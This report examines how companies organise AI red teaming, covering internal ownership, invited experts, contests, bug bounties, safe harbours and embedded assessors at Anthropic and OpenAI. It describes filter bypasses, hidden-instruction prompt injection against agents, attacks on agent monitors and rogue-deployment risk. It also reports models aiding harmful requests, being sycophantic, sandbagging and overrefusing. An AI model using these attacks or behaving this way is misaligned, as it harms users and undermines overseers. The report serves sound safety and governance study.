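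The product team can fix at least part of the problem in four of the five cases, but it isn't the lead tester in any of them. It should still check its own work, and it often knows where the system is fragile. But it has a launch date to meet, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the assistant is ready.

### Who has the job now

Recent surveys cover responsibility for AI security or AI governance, which are broader than red teaming, and most come from vendors. The *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) from Pentera, which sells security testing, is based on a December 2025 survey of 300 senior IT and security executives at large US companies. Of these, 56% said teams shared responsibility for AI security. Another 20% named the security team, 16% IT or infrastructure, 6% an outside provider and 2% the application or research team.

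The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) surveyed 300 IT and security professionals and found that security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, compared with Pentera's 20%. The difference may come mainly from the wording, since a security team can lead work that several departments own. Google, which sells AI and cloud services, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions.

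A more basic limitation of both surveys is that the respondents worked in IT or security. Product managers might have given their own teams more than 2%. McKinsey and Stanford University surveyed nearly 500 people who work on AI governance, risk or investment. According to a summary of that survey in *AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, technology, information-security and compliance functions mainly run AI governance. So compliance departments have a substantial role that the security surveys could easily miss.

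Some companies are setting up the specialist teams that Peterson recommends. In an undated Microsoft survey, 45% of respondents had a dedicated team for AI security and 35% planned one. Most of these teams report, or will report, to someone in charge of security. Microsoft, which sells security products to companies, presents the figures in a guide that advises them to form such a team.

Shared responsibility, the most common answer in Pentera's survey, differs from a mixed team, which has named members and a common plan. Under shared responsibility, the security and product teams may each assume that the other has tested the refund tool. HiddenLayer, which also sells AI security, reports that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in this figure, but the figure is easy to believe given how widely the other answers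 vary.

### Red teamers and the people who must fix what they find

A company can assign testing to the right people and still ignore them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked them to suggest others. Ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, and two had roles that linked universities and government. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers used two initial interviews to refine their questions, and the rest lasted 46 minutes on average. Two of the researchers independently coded transcripts and looked for recurring themes.

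Eleven participants described red teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive rework and a missed deadline, so managers had a reason not to want one. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

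Another participant tested an AI system for weather prediction. His team got into the back end, paused the sensors that fed the system, and generated false reports of disasters. At first the managers thought the reports might make good promotion on social media. When they understood what the attack meant, they became furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to repair it.

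The testers were also outnumbered and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, partly because men had complained or left. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Sinha and colleagues recommend shielding testers from such material and providing help afterwards. The department that takes on the testing would also have to budget for this.

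Compliance also affected what was tested. One expert received a government-backed list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst. If the insurer's compliance department alone sets the scope, the tests may cover only what a regulator is likely to punish.

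Working closely with developers may make red teamers less thorough. In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs. One researcher said that red teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults along the same lines and became less creative. In another case, a manager told testers to avoid published attacks, assuming that engineers would have fixed them. That was a bad assumption, because Microsoft's red team found that basic techniques often worked, and an attacker looking for an easy method will try published attacks first.

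Ren and colleagues also describe a limit of relying on domain specialists. A company building an AI therapy service brought in psychologists, who supplied questionnaires that worked well in clinics. Users found them confusing or tiresome when they came from a chatbot, and the company had to shorten them. The psychologists knew therapy but not how people behave with an AI. The insurer's claims specialists may likewise know every exclusion in a policy and still misjudge how a worried customer will read a two-line answer, so the insurer should also watch some real customers use the assistant.

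This is a small study of mostly young testers in one country. The accounts of disputes come only from the testers, not their managers, and some participants tested models rather than finished products. The study can't show how common these problems are, or whether security teams, AI teams or mixed teams do better. It does suggest that who a team reports to matters at least as much as which department it belongs to. A security team that has to please the head of product is in much the same position as the tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win.

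Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are still easy to make and findings cause less resentment. This could worsen the other problem they describe, because testers who spend a year with the developers may come to think like them. The insurer could reduce that risk by using different people at different stages. A mixed group, including the product team, would list possible failures at the start, and security staff who had not worked on the design would attack the assistant before launch.

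The two teams will still disagree about some findings. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company needn't address every risk its red team finds, but want it to track the findings, set priorities, and check that each repair hasn't caused a new problem. If the security team can still trigger a refund in one attempt out of fifty, the head of product will want to launch and the head of security may not. Neither should decide alone, because the head of product is hurt by a delay and the head of security gets the blame for a breach. A manager with authority over both should decide, and should write down the reason if the insurer launches with the flaw.

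## What do outside testers add?

Outside testers may be more willing to deliver bad news than the people in the insurer's dispute over the refund tool, who all work for the insurer. They may also know things that nobody on the staff knows, and a company can involve far more of them than it could employ. But they usually know less about the system, and someone else decides what to do with their findings. A virologist under contract to OpenAI and a hobbyist competing for a prize will find very different things.

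### Experts whom the developer invites

OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) divides the work into four steps.

OpenAI starts by choosing testers. Its staff write threat models based on early test results, known problem areas and the system's expected uses, then look for people with relevant expertise. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, they included misleading images and bias, which called for testers with different experience. Staff set the initial priorities because they know the model best, but the outside testers can add to them.

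The next step is to decide which version of the system the testers will get. Each version answers a different question:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage | It is harder to use, and the finished product will behave differently |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model's trained refusals work | Other protections are still missing |
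| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether the layers of protection work together | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the released product |
| After release | How well the real product resists attack | Users already have it |

OpenAI then gives the testers instructions and access to the system. It leaves the instructions open if it wants them to find unknown risks, but may specify the subject and the format of the results if it already has a particular threat in mind. Testers can use software to run many prompts automatically through an API, or use the ordinary product to see what a user would see. They record each prompt and answer, the type and severity of any harm, and their reasons for that assessment.

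Finally, OpenAI compares the findings with its policies. Some findings fit no existing policy, so staff have to write a new one or decide how the model should behave. OpenAI also turns some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts from the testers' prompts, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the harmful requests. OpenAI can easily repeat such a test on later models without bringing the experts back.

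Invited testers have found problems that led to changes. Some got around DALL-E's filter for sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look similar to what the filter blocks, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Others found that GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's own voice. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards against this and tests for it. OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often it acts on what testers find.

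OpenAI also pays specialist organisations for longer or more technical assessments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations tested GPT-5 for abilities including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Some had versions with fewer safeguards. Several could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This text can reveal deliberate underperformance that isn't visible in the answers. In separate work, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a version that refuses nothing and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI doesn't count the biology exercise as red teaming, because the experts were measuring the model's abilities rather than attacking a safeguard.

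A deployer like the insurer would more likely hire a security firm for a single assessment, at roughly the $25,000 to $200,000 that Forrester quotes. Pentera's survey suggests that few companies outsource all of the work.

### University labs

Microsoft's red team had already asked whether refusals that a model learns in English would carry over to languages with little training data. Microsoft says it started its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 partly because no company can easily hire experts in every language and region. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's two parts: funding for 18 university labs on six continents, and a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's tests when its own staff lack knowledge of a language, a culture or a type of attack.

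The university money comes as unrestricted gifts, so Microsoft doesn't tell the labs what to study or produce. A lab could use its gift to investigate a weakness in a Microsoft product, or spend it on work that Microsoft's red team never uses. This makes the university part of EXTRA closer to research funding than to commissioned red teaming. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whom Microsoft quotes, hopes it will draw attention to risks in places with few resources. A team at headquarters could easily overlook those risks.

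The known gifts are small. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and Pistorius (2026) gives the same figure for Professor Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000. At Forrester's prices, each gift would pay for one basic automated test. A gift of that size may help a lab with work already under way, but it can't support a team that tests every new Microsoft model.

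### Rival developers

A rival developer has the experience and computing power to test large models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Each relaxed some of the filters outside its models so that the other's tests could run. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day.

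Anthropic compared four OpenAI models with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most laborious part, a Claude model invented difficult situations and played the user in long conversations with each model. Claude Opus 4 then graded the behaviour, usually without being told which model it was grading. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

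GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, when their system prompts encouraged it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI, in turn, found that the Claude models followed their system prompts well but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

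OpenAI and Anthropic each published findings that favoured the other's models, so these results show little sign of bias, even though a rival has a commercial reason to make the other company look bad. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results generally matched problems it was already working on, so it learned little about its main weaknesses. But it valued the less familiar tests, such as those for whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

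Even these expert testers had limited access. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and its tools didn't work with o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. Some of OpenAI's tests reused attacks developed against its own models, so those tests could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against exact comparisons. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out in August, so the findings could improve later models but came too late to affect these releases.

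The boundary between rival, academic and outsider isn't always clear. Bowman, the first author of Anthropic's report, is also one of three leaders of the NYU group that Microsoft's alliance now supports.

### Contests and bug bounties

Contests bring in people a company would not have thought to invite. Participants in the 2023 event at DEF CON tested chatbots, and those in a spring 2025 contest tested agents, which can use tools as well as talk. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan AI, the UK's AISI and others, reports the results of the 2025 contest.

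The contest ran on Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which model they faced. Each setting had its own tools, rules and definition of success. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Software judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal to human experts from AISI.

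Almost 2,000 people in the contest made about 1.8 million attack attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives a higher overall attack success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session could apparently include several attempts. Every model sometimes failed on every type of forbidden behaviour.

Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The difference was largest when the goal was a forbidden action, where the success rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. For the insurer, this suggests that instructions hidden in a broker's document are more likely to produce a false refund than a persistent customer's requests.

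The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. With ten attempts, most models broke them for nearly all the behaviours. Because the organisers had kept only attacks that worked, these figures show how much an attacker gains from a shared collection of good attacks, not how often a typical attack succeeds. More capable models were not consistently more robust. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so a company can't use these figures to predict how a current model would do.

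The contest's $171,800 prize fund came to less than $3 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks. No company could hire staff to find that many failures at that price. But many of the successes may have been variations on the same idea. Some prizes depended on the number of successes and others on speed, so participants had good reason to repeat a method that worked.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for valid reports of flaws in a real product. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, up from $17 million paid to 344 researchers the year before. These payments cover all Microsoft products, not only AI. At one event about cloud and AI products, researchers submitted nearly 700 reports and earned $2.3 million, about five times the probable total of the EXTRA gifts.

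Bounties suit flaws that a researcher can demonstrate and a company can verify, such as a way to read another customer's file. They are harder to run for AI behaviour, because the company has to decide in advance which bad answers it will pay for. OpenAI's misuse bounty accepts reports of potential material harm even without a security vulnerability, according to ITPro. Someone also has to read the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used software curl, closed its bounty after receiving dozens of reports that identified no real flaw. Poor reports written by AI are a growing burden, especially for small open-source projects.

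### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, but doing so may break the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

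A ban can end a project, and some researchers also fear a lawsuit or prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. It isn't clear how much AI research this covers. For example, a person who gets a chatbot to give racist advice may have violated the company's rules without breaking into a system.

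One remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard version for AI in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, and make limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work. Companies can advertise their participation with a banner on their HackerOne profile (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

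The promise applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the insurer adopted it, a researcher could safely test the insurer's document search and refund tool, but the insurer could not promise that the model developer would tolerate the same jailbreak attempts. So researchers who test a product made by two companies may need permission from both.

HackerOne's announcement names no company that had adopted the AI version of its safe harbour. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a self-published count of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, gives a rough indication of how uptake might go. By May 2026, 171 of them (29%) had adopted HackerOne's 2022 safe harbour for conventional security research. If the AI version spreads at the same rate, most programmes will still lack it several years from now.

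Researchers also need to know whether they can publish what they find. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, researchers should do only what is necessary to prove a vulnerability and notify the company before revealing it. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Such coordination is ordinary practice in cybersecurity, where the delay gives the company time to fix the flaw. It works less well when nobody knows how to fix the flaw fully, as with prompt injection, because it is unclear when the delay should end.

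Account bans remain a practical worry for researchers, who might avoid work that looks like an attack. In October 2026 a security researcher who uses the name log4j said OpenAI had closed his account for "Cyber Abuse", according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. He had recently published work on taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and he denied using OpenAI's products to look for the flaws. OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban, so the case proves little about its policy.

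### How much say should outsiders have?

Companies and their critics both want outside testing, but they disagree about whether testers should need an invitation. OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers, but it vets applicants, commissions the tests and decides who does each one. Klyman and colleagues and Stanford HAI want protection for testers no company has chosen, because a company that picks its testers also strongly influences what they look for.

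Outside testers can choose what to test. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, for example, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed, meaning they gave at least one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. Developers have little reason to pay for such a comparison of their competitors, and they would not need to publish their own results.

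Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* uses this research to argue that safety measurement is too private. Developers set their own standards and have no duty to publish the results, while public rankings of models' abilities change within hours of a release. Meta, whose Llama 3.1 was among the models tested, told CBS News that the model undergoes safety evaluations, including simulated attacks, and that its rules prohibit harmful use. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that it measured whether a model gave the requested answer, not whether anyone could use that answer to carry out an attack. Outside testers need scrutiny too, because a strict pass mark and a frightening subject attract press coverage.

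Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a new jailbreak can help attackers, and that testers with early access may gain an advantage in their own research or business. Researchers are also hard to tell from attackers. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* describes five cases in which Anthropic closed the accounts of scientists working on dangerous diseases. The company suspected that the users had links to governments or militaries in banned countries, or were trying to hide their location, but it accepted that their work might have been legitimate. These scientists were using the model for biology, not testing it, but a tester who asks the same questions to see whether the model refuses could look much the same to a monitoring system.

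These reasons are strongest for unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which could do real damage if misused. They are much weaker for a product already on sale, because attackers can buy an account and ignore the terms of service. A ban on unapproved testing therefore mostly deters people who want to report what they find. Companies should be able to choose who tests an unreleased model, but they should offer a safe harbour for testing released products.

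Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed assessors in their companies, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what the assessors see.

A company can also invite outside testers to look responsible. Feffer and colleagues' phrase "security theater" fits a company that advertises its famous testers and says little about what they found. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI cite that paper and agree that red teaming can't settle every risk. They also say that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company, and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Such thresholds would keep a company from inviting excellent testers and then setting its own pass mark, which the testers can't prevent by themselves.

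### Pay and harm

Red teamers have to think like abusers and read or view what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can harm testers psychologically, particularly those from marginalised groups. This makes choosing a team difficult, because people who have experienced racism may be the best at recognising it in a model's answers, but testing for it will expose them to more.

Ahmad and colleagues call for testers to have mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but they don't report what OpenAI paid its testers or what support it gave them. Ren and colleagues found that even employees often go without such support. An outsider on a short contract has even less claim on the company if effects of the work appear months later.

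The work can also be irregular. Some members of OpenAI's network may work as few as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. This is a minor commitment for a salaried professor, but nobody could live on it. If the 2025 contest had divided its prize fund equally, each participant would have received about $86 for an average of some 900 attempts. The actual prizes depended on success, so many participants probably earned nothing. Microsoft's bounties averaged about $36,000 per successful researcher, but that average excludes everyone whose reports earned no award.

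OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, sometimes as free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it on principle. Paying regardless of the result is fairer to testers than a bounty, and it removes one reason to exaggerate a finding. Contest organisers could argue that participants choose to enter and that a prize gives people without credentials a way into the field. That argument is reasonable for a month-long game with simulated tools, but it would be a poor excuse for asking volunteers to sort through violent or sexual material. A company should treat that as paid work with proper support.

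Ahmad and colleagues hope automated testing will reduce the time people spend on harmful content. It could do so for attacks that software can already generate and judge. But the work left for people may be the most difficult, since they would mainly see cases the software couldn't handle.

### What outsiders can't see or fix

Some tests require equipment and skills that few organisations apart from the big developers have. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter, and it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious expert could make it. Finding out required large training runs, so OpenAI did the training itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks.

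Short engagements are a more common problem. A tester with ten hours a year will spend much of that time learning what the system does. Findings also go out of date when the company changes the model. As models improve, testers need more effort to get a dangerous answer and more expertise to recognize it. A company can keep some of the value by turning good attacks into regression tests, but someone has to come back to look for attacks those tests don't include.

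Lack of context can also make a true finding misleading. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the API rather than in ChatGPT, whose additional instructions and filters might have blocked some harmful answers. Conversely, if a refund request fails when an outsider tests the insurer's assistant, the tester may not know whether the model resisted the attack or the payment software was offline.

Outside testers also can't fix the problems they find or delay the launch. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and companies may disagree about what counts as acceptable behaviour, and the company's view prevails. In the review of gpt-oss, OpenAI changed its final method in response to the reviewers, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. A modest improvement would be for companies that hire outside testers to promise, before the test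 begins, the same kind of written answer to each serious finding.

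## How independent are testers who depend on the company for access?

Outside testers can see much more if they work inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to host embedded assessors, who work for another organisation but can use some of the developer's internal systems. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can do by prompting a finished product.

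This access gives the company more control over the testers. Tech Against Terrorism could publish its comparison of 130 models without permission because it had learned nothing confidential. But before handing over training records, a developer can require a contract that lets it limit the questions, approve the people on both sides of an interview, and remove passages from the final report. An assessor who rejects these terms does not get to see the records.

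How much of this control the company keeps depends on negotiation. A Reuters story on CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. One person familiar with such dealings said they are difficult because the information a reviewer needs to judge the risk may also be information the company considers crucial intellectual property.

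### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. They received company computers and office space. METR is in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

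OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had already tried out a short arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August.

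The table compares the terms. Dashes mark terms that are unclear.

| Arrangement | People | Duration | Systems open to them | Staff interviews | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | — | One narrow review | Material for that review | — | — | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | — | — | More information than in the first tier | — | Anthropic can require it; assessors can object publicly | No approval needed |
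| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | 6 | — | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exceptions | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR can object publicly | No approval needed |
| OpenAI and Apollo | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
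| OpenAI and METR | — | — | Checkpoints and records from one training run | — | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | — | 6 weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Approved researchers | Confidential information | Yes, except results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Internals of models in training | — | Confidential information | Yes, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
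| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | 2 | 3 weeks | Internal code and documentation, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the testers could not independently reveal that it had | A broad summary only |

METR appears in three rows, with very different terms in each. Its expertise didn't change between July and November, so the differences must come mostly from what each company would allow and the purpose of each exercise.

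Anthropic gives outside testers with more access more freedom to publish. METR has the most access and can publish without permission, while SecureBio has the least and needs permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new assessor, but it also gives the assessor a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in its first reports, when it has the least protection.

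### What a redaction can hide

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that the company won't be able to silence its new evaluators. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, but it can still require METR to remove information. The important protection is METR's right to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what the passage contained. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's wording on this.

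METR and Redwood had no such protection in the pilot at OpenAI. They found several flaws in the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to a later Reuters story on CNA. OpenAI had good reason to keep the details private, since they could help someone evade the monitoring, but that doesn't justify stopping the testers from saying that OpenAI had removed something. METR and Redwood had been able to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, and they said they expected more openness in future.

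Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But employees are most useful to an assessor when they know something the records don't show, and Apollo will then depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

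METR's review of Anthropic in November shows how redaction works in practice better than any contract does. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of help from AI. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month and that its chief executive had recently called for the industry to slow down.

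METR could hardly have chosen a more awkward time to publish this, so the review is good evidence that an assessor who depends on a company for access can still embarrass it. But METR also said that Anthropic's redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. He replied that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real danger if faster development is itself a risk, though it is also a convenient argument for a company with competitors. (McCandlish said this review was separate from the new embedded arrangement, so it didn't test the October terms.)

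Readers can at least ask an assessor to show which conclusions they must take on trust. METR tried to mark where it relied on private evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier assessment of Anthropic. The private evidence included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Assessing companies instead of models

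Most of the tests described so far examine one model, usually just before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assesses companies, because a company's most capable model may be one that only its staff use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches.

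The report covers the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR divided its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). Some of the evidence on safeguards came from an exercise at Anthropic in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's agents.

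METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They did have other kinds of influence, and METR was unusually frank about them:

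- Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information. So readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the change was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR rarely contested redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question.
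- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR said it stood by its conclusions, but that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls. The last item on the list matters most to buyers choosing between suppliers, who would like to know which company monitors its agents best. METR's need to maintain those relationships gave it a reason not to tell them.

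A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring. But by October both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised to admit assessors, so a well-known evaluator would have embarrassed them by walking out. That risk may help explain why METR got better terms from Anthropic, although it evidently didn't have the same effect at OpenAI.

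### Who chooses the assessors, and who pays them?

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include being financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate and holding no shares in it.

METR is largely independent financially. It relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free use of them, some of which goes toward its own research and engineering. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That funding would let it keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill, but it can't get access to that company's unreleased models anywhere else.

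Accenture, the consulting firm, is a harder case. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so it doesn't need Anthropic to survive. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and that business would suffer if its evaluators found a leading model unsafe to use.

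OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire raises similar doubts. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to find faults during training. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, a company has a conflict of interest if the firm it assesses might buy it.

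Even when an assessor takes no money, the company has chosen it, and that choice affects which problems come to light, however good the assessor is. METR, Apollo and Transluce are credible choices, and thezvi, who is critical of the terms, calls the four assessors "good picks". The bigger dispute at OpenAI is about what assessors may examine.

### The case against OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this, and the terms support that criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk meaningfully with employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers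 worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes her comparing the arrangement to that of an employee who can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessor's team and the staff they may speak to, and that it has set different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the agreements support most of the magazine's description. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement about its scope.

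thezvi makes what is perhaps the most important criticism. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could finish all of the agreed work without finding out whether OpenAI had ignored an internal warning before a launch.

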